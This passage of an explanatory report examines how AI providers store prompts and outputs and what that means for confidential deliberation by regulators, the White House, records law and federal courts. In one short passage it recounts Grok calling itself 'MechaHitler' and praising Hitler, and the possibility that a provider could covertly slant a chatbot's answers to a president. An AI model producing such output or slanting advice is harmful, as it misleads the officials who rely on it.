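# AI providers' data retention and confidential deliberation in public institutions

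## Why institutions deliberate in private, and what an AI service keeps

Courts, cabinets, regulators and armed forces make many of their decisions in private. Their members draft options, object to them and reject some before the institution announces a result, and the law in most countries shields part of these discussions from outsiders. Officials now do some of this work with commercial AI services such as ChatGPT (OpenAI), Claude (Anthropic), Gemini (Google) and Copilot (Microsoft). Both chambers of the US Congress have cleared their staff to use chatbots for official work, according to The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*, and aides use them to draft amendments and prepare questions for hearings.

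The prompt is what the user sends to the model, including attached files, and the output is what the model returns. The provider, the company that runs the service, often stores both. A log is any stored copy of them or of data derived from them. The drafts and minutes that civil servants have always produced mostly stayed in the institution's own files, under its rules on access and destruction. A log is often stored on the provider's machines, where the provider's terms and the laws that bind the provider govern who may read it and how long it is kept.

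### The case for confidentiality, and its limits

The best-known American statement of the case for private deliberation is *United States v. Nixon* (1974). A special prosecutor had subpoenaed recordings of President Richard Nixon's conversations with his advisers for a criminal trial, and Nixon claimed an absolute privilege to withhold them. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted his premise that advisers need confidentiality. The justices wrote that people who expect their remarks to be published "may well temper candor with a concern for appearances", which harms the decision. They added that advisers need to be able to explore alternatives in blunt terms that many would use only in private. As an example, they cited the Constitutional Convention of 1787, which met in complete privacy and whose records stayed sealed for more than thirty years.

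The same reasoning applies to courts. The justices likened a president's expectation of confidentiality to that of judges in their deliberations. On juries, they quoted Justice Benjamin Cardozo, who had warned in 1933 that publishing jurors' arguments and ballots might stifle their debate. Judges should also be able to change their minds between draft and judgment without the losing side arguing from the draft.

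Cabinets in Britain and in countries that borrowed its system follow a convention of collective responsibility. Ministers may disagree in private, but each must defend the decision in public or resign. A record of who argued against a policy undermines this convention, because opponents can quote a minister's doubts against the policy she has to defend.

Regulators often worry that someone will trade on a leaked decision. Anyone who sees a competition authority's draft merger ruling early has a good idea of which way the two companies' share prices will move. Armed forces worry that an adversary will learn which options their staff are weighing and prepare for them. American courts defer most to official secrecy in military matters. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court held that a judge should not insist on examining evidence that might expose military secrets, even alone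 in chambers.

Ordinary US agencies rely on the deliberative process privilege, which lets them withhold advice and discussion that precede a decision. Its purpose, in a Supreme Court phrase quoted by the Department of Justice, is "to prevent injury to the quality of agency decisions". FOIA Wiki's *Deliberative Process Privilege*, a reference page on the US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), also lists two narrower aims, which are to keep proposed policies from being disclosed before they are adopted and to avoid confusing the public with reasons that were not ultimately the grounds for the agency's action.

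This protection is limited in scope and time. The Social Security Administration releases purely factual passages in a deliberative document unless they are too entangled with the advice to separate or would reveal the deliberation. The privilege continues after the decision, but Congress ended it for records that are at least 25 years old when someone requests them, in a clause quoted in the Department of Justice's *Exemption 5* training slides. In a lawsuit, the opposing party's need for a document can override the privilege, according to the department's guide to the Act.

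Nixon himself lost because the justices held that a general interest in confidentiality must yield to a specific need for evidence in a criminal trial. They doubted that advisers would be less candid because of "infrequent occasions of disclosure", and they told the trial judge to review the recordings in private and remove everything irrelevant. The ruling therefore assumes that disclosure is rare and that a judge screens the record before it becomes public. Provider logs make both assumptions less secure, because copies are made by default and some of the ways a copy can leave the provider don't involve a judge.

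### The path of a prompt

Suppose an official at a competition regulator is finishing a draft decision to block a merger. She pastes the draft into a chatbot and asks which of the draft's points are weakest. This is sensible, since the merging companies' lawyers will look for the same weaknesses.

What happens to her prompt depends partly on how she reached the model. She may have used a consumer account, a personal account under the provider's standard public terms, or an enterprise account, which her institution holds under a negotiated contract. Or the regulator's software may have sent her request through the provider's application programming interface (API), a channel for programs rather than people.

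Her device encrypts the text before sending it, usually with the TLS protocol, so that someone tapping the network sees only scrambled data. That protection ends at the server that receives the request, which has to decrypt it and may belong to a contractor. OpenAI, for example, uses the network company Cloudflare for requests to its US and European regional addresses, so that decryption takes place within the chosen region.

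The draft is now readable text on a machine that the regulator does not control. The model splits it into tokens (fragments of words), converts them to numbers and computes an answer one token at a time. Nothing of the draft stays in the model afterwards, so Microsoft, which runs OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud, describes them as stateless. Only what the provider's other systems store along the way remains.

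The first such copy is the cache. Processing a long document takes a lot of computation, so the provider temporarily keeps the intermediate results in case the official asks a follow-up question about the same draft. These results are arrays of numbers rather than sentences, though they derive from her text. For API requests, OpenAI may store them in encrypted form for up to 24 hours on the machines that ran the model. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company holds them in memory and deletes them promptly once the cache period ends.

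A chat product also saves the conversation so that the official can return to it later. Data stored to make a feature work is called application state. ChatGPT keeps regular chats until the user deletes them or a workspace policy removes them. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, deleting a chat does not delete a file saved separately in the user's account. If the official attached her draft instead of pasting it, she may have to delete both the chat and the file.

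Microsoft 365 Copilot stores prompts and responses in a hidden folder of the user's own mailbox, according to a Microsoft employee writing as davidrobbins (2026) in *Collecting Microsoft 365 Copilot Data with Microsoft Purview eDiscovery*. The institution's investigators can search them there and rebuild them as transcripts. Copilot also stores "memories", short notes about the user, which remain after the conversation they came from is deleted.

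Safety classifiers, separate programs that score text for signs of misuse, also process the prompt and the output. Microsoft filters both in real time. OpenAI reserves the right to run classifiers on any business data and treats the resulting scores as metadata containing none of the customer's text, according to a clause reproduced by the policy tracker ConductAtlas. Anthropic keeps classifier results even for customers with zero data retention (ZDR), a contract setting under which the provider, with listed exceptions, does not store prompts and outputs after answering. A merger decision is unlikely to trip a classifier, but a prosecutor's file on child abuse or a defence ministry's paper on nerve agents may well do so, because the wording resembles that of the people the classifiers are meant to catch.

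The provider may then keep the prompt itself in an abuse-monitoring log, which it holds for a set period to detect misuse. OpenAI generates these logs by default for API use and keeps them for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if it needs them to protect its services or other people from harm. Anthropic keeps the prompts and outputs of flagged consumer chats for up to two years and their scores for up to seven (*How long do you store my data?*). The same periods apply to commercial customers (*How long do you store my organization’s data?*).

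Providers' reviewers usually read content only if something has gone wrong, except on consumer services. On Azure, Microsoft's reviewers can open prompts only after the monitoring system has flagged them or found them in a suspicious pattern. Each reviewer needs a manager's approval and works from a secured workstation. For consumer ChatGPT, OpenAI lets authorised staff and contractors read content to investigate abuse or a security incident, give support, handle legal matters and, unless the user has opted out, improve its models. Google sends a subset of chats in its consumer Gemini app to human reviewers for quality and safety. Under its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Google keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes her activity. Google detaches chats from the user's account before passing them to outside reviewers, but this would do little to protect a draft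 decision that names the regulator and both companies. OpenAI and Google both ask consumers not to enter confidential or sensitive material that they would not want a reviewer to see.

AI providers use some prompts to train later models, and for consumer accounts this depends on the user's settings. If a consumer consents, Anthropic may hold her chats in its training pipeline, in de-identified form, for up to five years. If she changes her mind, she can keep her chats out of future training, but they remain in models that Anthropic has already trained.

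OpenAI and Anthropic remove a deleted chat from the user's view immediately and from their systems within 30 days, unless security or legal obligations require them to keep it. For files that an enterprise user saved in ChatGPT, backups may keep a copy for up to 30 more days.

### Consumer, enterprise and API accounts

Transport, decryption and processing work in much the same way for all three kinds of access, and the differences start with storage. The retention periods below are from the providers' terms as of late 2026.

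| Step | Consumer account | Enterprise account | API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved conversation | OpenAI, Anthropic: until the user deletes it. Google: 18 months by default | OpenAI: until the user deletes it, or a period the institution sets (at least 90 days) | OpenAI: nothing, 30 days or until deleted, depending on the feature |
| Safety retention | OpenAI: temporary chats up to 30 days. Anthropic: flagged chats up to 2 years | Anthropic: flagged chats up to 2 years | OpenAI: all prompts up to 30 days. Anthropic: flagged content up to 2 years |
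| Staff access | OpenAI: abuse, support, legal matters, model improvement | Usercentrics on OpenAI: incidents, recovery with permission, legal duty | ConductAtlas on OpenAI: engineering support, abuse, legal compliance |
| Training | Depends on the user's settings | OpenAI: no, unless the customer opts in | OpenAI, Anthropic: no, unless the customer agrees |
| Deletion | OpenAI, Anthropic: within 30 days of the user's request | OpenAI, Anthropic: within 30 days of the user's request | Anthropic: automatic within 30 days, with exceptions |

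An enterprise contract provides for less deletion than many buyers probably assume. It keeps prompts out of training by default and gives the institution control over settings and access, but the provider still stores the chats. OpenAI's *Data governance and compliance* (2025) describes indefinite storage as the default for ChatGPT Enterprise and warns administrators that shorter periods may make the product less useful. OpenAI also keeps chats indefinitely in the smaller Business workspaces. Anthropic stores transcripts of some sessions on its commercial customers' own machines for six years by default, so that administrators can audit them. API access generally leaves the least data with the provider, although an institution has to build or buy software to use it. The table's weakest entry is its account of who at OpenAI may open an Enterprise conversation, because it comes from a summary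 by Usercentrics, a privacy-software vendor.

Officials do not always use the account their institution chose for them. One congressional aide told The Washington Post that he had loaded years of contacts and text messages into a personal Claude account to build a database of reporters. House guidance forbids giving a chatbot sensitive material such as constituents' details, but most of the staff members the Post interviewed did not know the rules. The table can also go out of date. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) warns policymakers that providers can change their terms without notice.

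### What a prompt history adds to the finished document

A published merger decision gives the reasons the regulator settled on, while the official's chat lists and explains the decision's weakest points in order, which is close to a draft of the companies' appeal. If she also asked whether selling part of the business would solve the problem, the chat history records a remedy the regulator considered and dropped, and a company that knew of it could offer slightly less.

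The timing of AI use can also be revealing. OpenAI gives enterprise administrators time-stamped records of conversations and files. Microsoft's audit logs record who used Copilot and when, but not the text. Even without the text, a burst of late-night activity in the mergers unit can suggest that a ruling is near. When an investigator's keyword search in Microsoft's system matches one message, an optional setting adds whatever else the user and Copilot exchanged in that conversation in the twelve hours before and after it.

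A chat history can also mislead. An official who asks a chatbot to argue that the merger is harmless may not believe it, and a stranger reading the log cannot easily tell whether the official was testing the argument or had real doubts about the case against the merger. The deliberative process privilege exists partly to prevent this kind of confusion over reasons that officials considered and dropped. Prompts are more likely than memos to cause it, because people type them quickly and without a reader in mind.

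Many institutions have chosen the same few providers. Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* lists British government agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and $200 million Pentagon contracts for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The House of Representatives bought 6,000 Copilot licences in 2025. One provider may therefore hold a regulator's draft, a ministry's briefing on the same merger and the questions that the merging companies' lawyers asked the same chatbot. A single intrusion or court order could in principle reach all three. However, providers separate customers' data (Microsoft does so for its human-review store, and keeps a separate store in each region), and a large cloud company probably defends its machines better than a small regulator could, so concentration may make failures less likely even though each one could expose more.

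### Five exposure routes

A retained prompt can reach someone outside the deliberation in five ways.

Provider staff and contractors can read it during abuse investigations, technical support or quality review. The provider's rules limit this access, but the regulator has to take the provider's word that its employees follow them. An employee with access might hold shares in the merging companies.

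Intruders can steal a stored conversation from the provider, a contractor or the official's own account. An intruder with a stolen password can read the whole saved history, so a chat kept for a long time is a better target than a 30-day log that only the provider's systems can open.

Litigants can obtain the chats an AI service keeps through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which a court can order a party to hand over relevant records. If merging companies appeal a regulator's decision, they may ask for its prompts, and US courts have begun to rule on whether using a chatbot gives up a privilege. Even when the regulator is not a party, a lawsuit against the provider can stop the deletion of users' chats, as OpenAI told customers when The New York Times sought its records.

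States can use a warrant, subpoena or other order to demand the data a provider keeps, which is known as compelled disclosure. Google lists enforceable governmental requests among its grounds for processing Gemini chats. When a regulator outside the United States reviews a merger, the government with power over the provider may also be the government of one of the merging companies.

Public records law can open it to anyone who asks. A journalist or a rival firm can request the regulator's records, and the regulator can easily search the prompts stored in its own Copilot mailboxes. In the United States, the regulator could withhold the official's question about weak points as deliberative for the first 25 years. It would normally have to release the purely factual passages she pasted in, unless another exemption covered them.

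## The president's questions to Grok: cabinets and records law

Public records law can give outsiders access to officials' chatbot prompts and forbid officials to delete them. Americans argued over both effects in October 2026, after TIME magazine reported that President Donald Trump had discussed a possible military operation with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI.

### What TIME reported

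*What Trump Has Built* (Cortellessa, 2026) reports that Musk visited the Oval Office in December 2025 for a previously undisclosed meeting, and that Trump spent hours asking Grok about his presidency and legacy. American forces were at the time striking Venezuelan boats that Trump accused of smuggling drugs, and he asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026) reprints the passage in which an official who was present recalled Grok's answer, which described Maduro as a widely disliked dictator who ruled by repression and predicted that his fall would probably please many people in Venezuela. US forces seized Maduro on January 3, 2026.

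The account of the exchange comes from that one unnamed official. Bot Mutiny's *Trump Quizzed Grok on Maduro Capture Reaction, TIME Reports* (2026) pointed out that TIME printed no response from the White House, Musk or xAI. AFP reported in The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026) that no evidence has emerged that Grok's answer determined the operation.

For confidentiality, the president's question matters more than Grok's answer, because anyone who read a stored copy in December 2025 would have learned that he was considering Maduro's capture weeks before it happened. Prosecutors later charged a US soldier with using classified information to bet on Maduro's removal on Polymarket, a prediction market, so early knowledge of the plan was valuable financially as well as militarily.

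Nobody has reported whose account the two men used, who typed, or whether the chat was saved. Trump or an aide may have had a consumer account, or Musk may have opened Grok on his own phone. A government account is also possible, because by then xAI had announced its Pentagon contract and, as FedScoop reported, offered its tools to every federal department, agency and office.

What xAI kept depends on these details. Under the policies xAI published in 2025, a consumer's conversation stayed in the account until the user deleted it. xAI then removed it from its systems within 30 days, with exceptions for legal and security reasons. The same 30 days applied to Private Chat, a mode that keeps a conversation out of the user's history. For requests through its API, xAI stored prompts and outputs for 30 days to check for abuse and then deleted them. The table shows what would probably have survived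 under those rules from a December 2025 conversation until October 28, 2026, when two members of Congress asked the White House to preserve the president's chats.

| Account and setting | xAI's copy in late October 2026 | Who could retrieve it |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's or an aide's consumer account, chat left in place | Whole conversation | The account holder |
| Musk's own account, chat left in place | Whole conversation | Musk |
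| Any consumer account, in Private Chat or with the chat deleted the same month | None since about the end of January, unless an exception applied | Probably nobody |
| Government software connected through the API | None since about the end of January, unless an exception applied | The agency, if its software kept a copy |

In half of these cases, the request to preserve the chat came about nine months too late. In another case, a private citizen would own the only full copy of a president's questions about a military operation.

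### The letter from Raskin and Garcia

Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia are the senior Democrats on the House Judiciary and Oversight Committees, respectively. In a letter to Trump, they claim that chatbot prompts written by him, his staff and his advisers are "the sole property of the United States" if they concern official duties, and that the same is true of the chatbots' answers (House Judiciary Committee Democrats, 2026). They name Grok, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity.

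They begin with war powers, writing that Trump consulted Grok but not Congress, which has the constitutional power to declare war, and so brought an error-prone technology into foreign policy. They cite a 2026 intelligence report claiming that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The US military was preparing to intercept the ship when officials found that the report's author had relied on a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. They also cite reporting that overreliance on AI contributed to a US strike on an Iranian school that killed at least 123 children.

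The complaint about Congress would be just as strong if Trump had consulted nobody, so it does little to show why the prompts should be kept. The report about the ship is a better argument for keeping them. Officials could correct it because they discovered where the claim about the cargo came from, and a saved exchange makes such a discovery much easier. However, no one has shown that Grok played a part in either episode.

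Raskin and Garcia then turn to security, recalling that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent details of impending strikes to his wife, his brother and his lawyer over unsecured channels. They add that Musk has large business interests in China, one of Maduro's closest allies. Tesla, his car company, took in $4.7 billion there between April and June 2026, about 17 percent of its revenue for the quarter. Their argument is about opportunity and motive and doesn't depend on evidence of a leak.

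The security concern is also in tension with the demand to preserve the conversation. If an unsecured chatbot is a danger, then every month that its maker stores the conversation adds to the danger. Raskin and Garcia reply in effect that future administrations need the record to learn from the mistake. That argument works if the government takes custody of the record, but much less well if the conversation stays on xAI's servers.

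Their remaining argument concerns the people who build chatbots. Musk had ordered changes to Grok so that it would give fewer "politically correct" answers, and in July 2025 it called itself "MechaHitler" and praised Adolf Hitler. A company that can change a chatbot's answers this much by accident could also deliberately slant a president's briefing. A transcript would help less here than the letter implies, because it shows what Grok answered but not why. To find out whether xAI had shaped the answer, an investigator would need the version of the model running that day and xAI's hidden instructions to it, which only xAI is likely to have.

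The two members asked for a closed-door briefing by 5 p.m. on November 11. It would cover retention policies, vendor contracts and cybersecurity, among other subjects (Wilkinson, *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, 2026). They also want to know whether providers may train models on government prompts, what keeps classified information out of the chatbots, and whether outsiders, including Musk, were present when Trump used Grok (Tech Times UK, *Did Trump Ask AI for Advice on Maduro?*, 2026). These are sensible questions, and a records officer could answer most of them in an afternoon.

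The White House's public reply was one sentence from an official to Politico: "The White House preserves all required records in accordance with the law" (repeated in Kimmins, 2026, *Trump Hit With Demand Over His Secret Chatbot Sessions*). No briefing or fuller answer appears to have become public by early December. Members of the minority can ask for a briefing but, unlike committee chairs, cannot subpoena one. *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report* (Cortellessa, 2026) noted that Raskin and Garcia were in line to chair their committees if Democrats won the House in November.

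### The Presidential Records Act

The official's sentence depends on the word "required". Until the 1970s presidents treated their papers as private property. Nixon lost a Supreme Court case over his tapes, resigned, and then tried to keep control of them. Congress passed the Presidential Records Act in 1978 to preserve White House records and eventually let the public read them.

The Act gives the United States ownership, possession and control of presidential records. These are documentary materials that the president, his immediate staff or his advisory offices create or receive in the course of activities that "relate to or have an effect upon" his official duties. A typed question about the capture of a foreign leader clearly fits that definition. Questions about Trump's legacy are harder to classify, because the Act excludes purely personal material such as diaries and private political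 notes. A single long chat could contain both official and personal material.

The White House would have a better defence if Musk held the phone. If Trump spoke and Musk typed, the president's question was not a document, and the written prompt was created by someone who no longer worked for the government. Trump "received" the answer only by reading it on Musk's screen. But a lawyer could argue that Musk was acting as the president's typist. No court seems to have decided such a case.

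Since 2014 Congress has required White House staff who use private email or other messaging accounts for official business to copy each message to an official account or forward it there within 20 days. Read literally, the rule would not cover the conversation with Grok, because it applies to systems for communicating "between individuals" and a chatbot is not an individual. The general duty to preserve presidential records would still apply.

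That duty has always been hard to enforce. In 2019 a federal appeals court in Washington refused to intervene over White House staff's use of apps that erase messages once read. The Act also lets a president destroy records that no longer have value if he first gets the written views of the Archivist, who heads the National Archives.

On April 1, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions the executive branch normally follows, concluded that the Act is unconstitutional. White House Counsel David Warrington issued a new records policy the next day. Good Morning America quoted his argument that the presidency had existed for 200 years without Congress "invading the rights of the executive branch". Schiff (2026) and fellow Democratic senators wrote to Warrington that they feared the president and his staff would unlawfully destroy records. They asked him to confirm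 by May 8 that the White House would keep obeying the Act. A spokeswoman, Abigail Jackson, replied that the new policy "makes it clear that important records will be preserved".

Warrington is right about the history, but it doesn't fully support his conclusion, because for most of those 200 years presidents and their heirs could burn their papers, and some did. Jackson's word "important" is also narrower than the Act, which covers records relating to official duties whether or not the White House considers them important. If importance were the test, someone in the White House would have to decide which chats were important, possibly including his own.

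A federal court issued an injunction in May 2026, and the administration appealed. On August 27, Garcia, Raskin and other members of Congress filed an amicus brief (a brief from non-parties) defending the Act (House Oversight Committee Democrats, 2026). The official's statement in October was therefore consistent with two opposite policies. If the Act is valid, the White House must keep the president's official prompts, but if the Office of Legal Counsel is right, the Act requires nothing, and the White House could delete the prompts and still be preserving "all required records".

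### When a prompt becomes a federal record

Ordinary agencies come under a different statute, the Federal Records Act of 1950. On August 21, 2026, William Fischer, the government's acting chief records officer, sent agencies a memorandum on how the act applies to AI. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* starts from the principle that using an AI platform does not by itself create a federal record.

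Under the statutory definition, an agency must have made or received the information in connection with public business. The agency must also have preserved the information, or the information must be "appropriate for preservation", as evidence of the agency's activities or for its own value. The Presidential Records Act has no equivalent preservation requirement, so a president's prompt qualifies as a record more easily than a civil servant's.

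For the second part, the Archives tells agencies to consider whether they used the material in official business or relied on it in making a decision, whether someone circulated it, whether it is in their systems and under their control, and whether they need it for a legal or business purpose. The Archives doesn't weight these factors, and each agency applies them to its own material.

Two of its examples show how the test works. In the first, an employee researching a white paper asks an AI platform exploratory questions and leaves the history on in case she wants it later. Her assignment changes, and she never uses or shares the answers. The exchange is probably not a record, just as rough notes in a desk drawer are not. In the second, an agency logs everything its employees do on its AI platform. Most of this log is not a record either, but when the security department extracts one employee's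 activity for a misconduct investigation, the extract becomes one.

The competition official who asked a chatbot for the weak points in her draft merger decision falls somewhere between these two. If she read the answer and closed the window, she has probably made a personal note. If she rewrote three paragraphs because of it, the agency relied on the exchange in a decision, and the exchange looks like a record, though it might be a short-lived one. The Archives treats material used to create a later record as "intermediary", and an agency may destroy it once the later record exists. The agency could lawfully delete her prompts on the day she files the final draft, unless a court case or a specific retention rule requires it to keep them.

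The Archives suggests that when officials use AI to search files for a freedom of information request, the agency may have to keep the search prompts in the case file, because it may later have to explain to a judge how it searched. The same reasoning could extend to benefits decisions or inspections, where a person who loses has an interest in knowing what the official asked the AI to look for.

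This is the strongest argument for keeping logs, and unlike the one about Trump and Musk, it doesn't depend on a scandal. The Archives reminds agencies that their records must allow proper scrutiny by Congress and protect the rights of people affected by the government's actions. A colleague who advises an official can testify later, and there is often an email, but a chatbot's advice is recorded only in the log. Once the log is gone, nobody can check whether the official followed a bad answer.

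The candour argument from *Nixon* weighs against this. Officials who expect an archivist to read their questions may stop asking them, or ask on a personal phone, which is worse for both secrecy and accountability. Records law has traditionally dealt with this problem by separating the duty to keep records from the right to read them. Under the Presidential Records Act, a departing president can restrict access to certain records for up to 12 years, including confidential advice between him and his advisers. Whether a chatbot counts as an adviser is an open question. If it does not, Trump's chats with Grok could become public sooner than an aide's memo on the same subject, unless they were classified or otherwise restricted.

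### Stockholm and London

Other heads of government have been more open about their use of chatbots. In August 2025 the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper *Dagens Industri* that he often used ChatGPT and Le Chat, from the French company Mistral, for a second opinion. He would ask what others had done and whether his government should think the complete opposite. Critics objected that Swedes had not voted for ChatGPT, and security researchers warned about where the information might go. His spokesman said that no sensitive information went into the chatbots.

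That answer rests on a narrow view of what is sensitive. A prime minister who asks whether to do the opposite of a policy reveals that he has doubts about it, even if every fact in the prompt is already public. Cabinet secrecy exists largely to protect this kind of information. The Grok case differs in its stakes, since Kristersson described general policy questions, while Trump reportedly asked about an operation in which soldiers could die.

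*New Scientist* used Britain's Freedom of Information Act to obtain ChatGPT prompts written by Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, and published some of them in March 2025. His department refused a first request for his full history because it mixed personal and official use, but granted a narrower one for the official prompts. Kyle had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts he should appear on, and what terms such as "antimatter" and "digital inclusion" meant. His department said the tool did not replace the advice he received from officials.

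The contents were harmless, and looking up unfamiliar words is part of a minister's job. The release matters more as a precedent, because the department accepted that the public can request a minister's official prompts to a commercial chatbot, although it could still have withheld exchanges about unsettled policy under an exemption. It also had to separate Kyle's official use from his private use after the fact, which a separate work account would have avoided.

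In November 2026, a photograph drew attention to a Downing Street aide's use of a chatbot. Data retention settings cannot stop someone from photographing a screen or printout.

### Logs that only the provider holds

Kyle's department could release his history because someone there could open the account. The law is less clear when only the provider has a copy, as may be the case with the Grok conversation. The National Archives advises agencies that AI material which a platform such as ChatGPT or Claude "passively" retains is "not necessarily 'received' by an agency" unless someone downloads it or otherwise captures it in an agency system for official use.

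The wording leaves a gap because the Archives defines "made" to include anything employees create in the course of their duties. Under that definition, the official made her prompt, wherever it is stored, even if her agency never received the chatbot's answer. The prompt could then be a potential record while the answer is not. A cautious agency would save both, but one that prefers not to keep records could read the same wording as permission to let the provider's copy expire.

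The US Supreme Court held in 1989 that a document is an agency record under the Freedom of Information Act if the agency created or obtained it and controls it when the request arrives. An official cannot avoid the Act simply by moving documents elsewhere. In 2016 the appeals court in Washington ruled that the White House science office could not refuse a search merely because its director's emails were in an account at his former employer. Congress also extended the Act in 2007 to records that a contractor maintains for an agency "for the purposes of records management".

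A saved conversation in an agency's ChatGPT workspace probably meets the control test, since the agency's administrators can export or delete it. The abuse-monitoring log probably does not, because the provider keeps it for its own purposes, the agency usually cannot read it, and catching misuse is not records management. The Freedom of Information Act does not currently reach the president's conversation, because it does not cover a president or his immediate staff while he is in office, and presidential records become open to requests only five years after he leaves.

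Under the UK's Freedom of Information Act, a public authority "holds" information if another person holds it on the authority's behalf. In 2012 the Information Commissioner, who enforces the Act, applied this rule to emails about government business that Michael Gove, then education secretary, had exchanged through a private account. The rule also seems to cover official prompts in a minister's personal chatbot account. Again, it seems not to cover the provider's safety log, because OpenAI or Anthropic keeps that log on its own behalf.

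Sweden's constitution treats a digital recording as held by an authority if the authority can display it in readable form with equipment it uses. The prime minister's visible chat history could meet that test, but a log that only Mistral's or OpenAI's staff can open would not. Even if the chat history meets it, Swedish law generally keeps notes and drafts from the public until an authority archives them.

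The laws of all three countries can reach the copy that the official sees, but generally not the copy that the provider keeps for itself. A subpoena to the provider might still reach the second copy, but that takes a court or a legislature, so journalists and ordinary citizens can't issue one themselves.

Short retention periods also limit the time agencies have to save records. An agency that must preserve an exchange has to copy it into its own files before the provider deletes it, which may mean within 30 days. With zero data retention, there may be nothing left to copy once the answer appears, unless the agency's own software saves the exchange. A contract that protects the merger official's question from intruders can therefore leave her agency in breach of the Federal Records Act if nobody set up that software. Raskin and Garcia asked the White House to preserve prompts, but any conversation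 it had not already saved could be preserved only if the account's owner had kept it.

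## Draft rulings in public chatbots: courts

The US Freedom of Information Act does not cover the federal courts, so nobody can use it to request a judge's prompts. Prompts written by a judge or the judge's staff are more likely to be exposed through the provider. In October 2025 two federal judges acknowledged that members of their staff had used chatbots in preparing rulings that the judges had withdrawn that summer because of errors.

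Charles Grassley, the Republican chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, had written to both judges on October 6. He asked, among other things, whether anyone had entered non-public case information into an AI tool, according to the committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges' Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*.

### What went into the tools

In New Jersey, a law school intern used ChatGPT for legal research on a shareholders' lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. Neals (2025) wrote that the intern did so without asking permission or telling anyone, and against both the judge's policy and the law school's. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk in Mississippi used Perplexity, an AI search service, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to compile public information from the court's docket. The resulting order paused a state law against diversity, equity and inclusion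 programmes in public schools.

Neals wrote that the intern had no access to sealed, privileged, confidential or otherwise non-public case information, and Wingate wrote that his clerk had not entered any. Neither assurance fully covers the draft itself. An intern who does research for an opinion usually knows which issues the judge is working on and may know which way he is leaning, and could reveal this to a chatbot without entering a sealed document. Wingate's clerk entered public material, but the output went into an order that was confidential until the court docketed it on July 20, 2025. Perplexity's copy of the exchange would reveal little if the clerk asked only for a summary of the filings, but it would reveal the outcome if the clerk asked for reasons to grant the order.

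Neither letter mentions what kind of account the user had, whether its settings allowed training on the chat, or whether anyone deleted the chat. Judges would normally want these details when ordering litigants to hand over chat logs. Both men reported that the court clerk's office would keep a copy of the withdrawn ruling under the judiciary's records schedule.

Their reforms mostly concern accuracy. Wingate now has a second law clerk review every draft, and his staff print each cited case and attach it. These checks should catch invented cases, but they don't limit what a clerk types into a chatbot. Neals put his previously oral ban on generative AI into writing, which would keep drafts out of chatbots if everyone obeyed it. He made an allowance for ordinary research tools because they now have built-in AI features that users cannot avoid.

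### What a draft ruling is worth

CorMedix's shares trade publicly, so traders could profit from seeing Neals's ruling early, as they could from a draft merger decision. The parties have even more to gain. A defendant that learns it is about to lose can settle cheaply while the plaintiff still thinks the result is uncertain, and a debtor can move money abroad.

Sealed material includes trade secrets, informants' identities and the names of children. Some judges already treat it separately. Under the rules of Judge Allison Goddard's chambers (2025), staff need her express permission before they put sealed information or victims' names into any generative AI tool. Sealed material can also stay sensitive for longer than the outcome of a case, because an informant's name can still get someone killed two years later. An outcome loses most of its value on the day the court publishes it, so a log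 that the provider deletes after 30 days is a danger mainly when a ruling is close.

Appeals courts have a third kind of secret, the judges' disagreements, because several judges decide together and exchange drafts. A judge who asks a chatbot how to answer a colleague's objection reveals that the panel is split and roughly where. If the losing side learned this, it could aim its request for a rehearing at the judge with doubts. A leak might also put judges in danger. In May 2022 Politico published a draft of the US Supreme Court's opinion ending the constitutional right to abortion, more than seven weeks before the ruling. In June police arrested an armed man near Justice Brett Kavanaugh's home, and he told them he was upset about the draft. That leak did not involve a chatbot, and no ruling seems to have leaked through an AI provider so far.

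### How many judges and clerks use AI

The best figures on federal judges' use of AI come from *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026), which sent a survey in December 2025 to a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 active bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges. Of the 112 who replied, about 62 percent had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22 percent did so weekly or daily.

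Thirty-eight percent of respondents had used the AI research function of Westlaw, a legal database, making it the most popular tool. ChatGPT came next at 29 percent, though most of those judges used it rarely and none used it daily. If the respondents were typical, around 500 federal judges have used ChatGPT at work. Sampling error alone could move the 29 percent by about eight points either way.

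Few of the judges seem to be pasting in whole opinions. Of the 110 who answered a question about tasks, two used AI to draft documents that they file in cases, and five used it to inform decisions. Thirty percent used it for legal research. The figure for clerks and other staff was 40 percent, and Jaitley and colleagues suspect that judges undercount their staff's use. Several comments support this suspicion. One judge was not certain whether anyone in chambers used AI, and another did not know which platform a clerk had tried. A third judge did not use AI but had a spouse who did and who passed on the research findings. A court's contract with a provider is unlikely to cover that arrangement.

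Fewer than a quarter of the judges surveyed replied, and those uneasy about their own AI use had a reason not to reply. Only six appeals judges answered, so the survey gives almost no information about appeals courts, where judges on a panel may disagree. The findings cover tools, tasks and policies, but not what people typed into the tools.

Use has probably grown since. By March 2026 federal judges were trying AI for jury instructions and for questions to ask at hearings, according to Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026). A list of questions shows what troubles the judge about each side's case, which would help a lawyer preparing for the hearing.

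Jaitley and colleagues asked the judges about their rules for staff. A third permitted AI, a fifth formally prohibited it and a quarter had no official policy. One judge allowed only the AI tools inside Westlaw and Lexis, to keep court documents from spreading to the public.

### Three sets of rules

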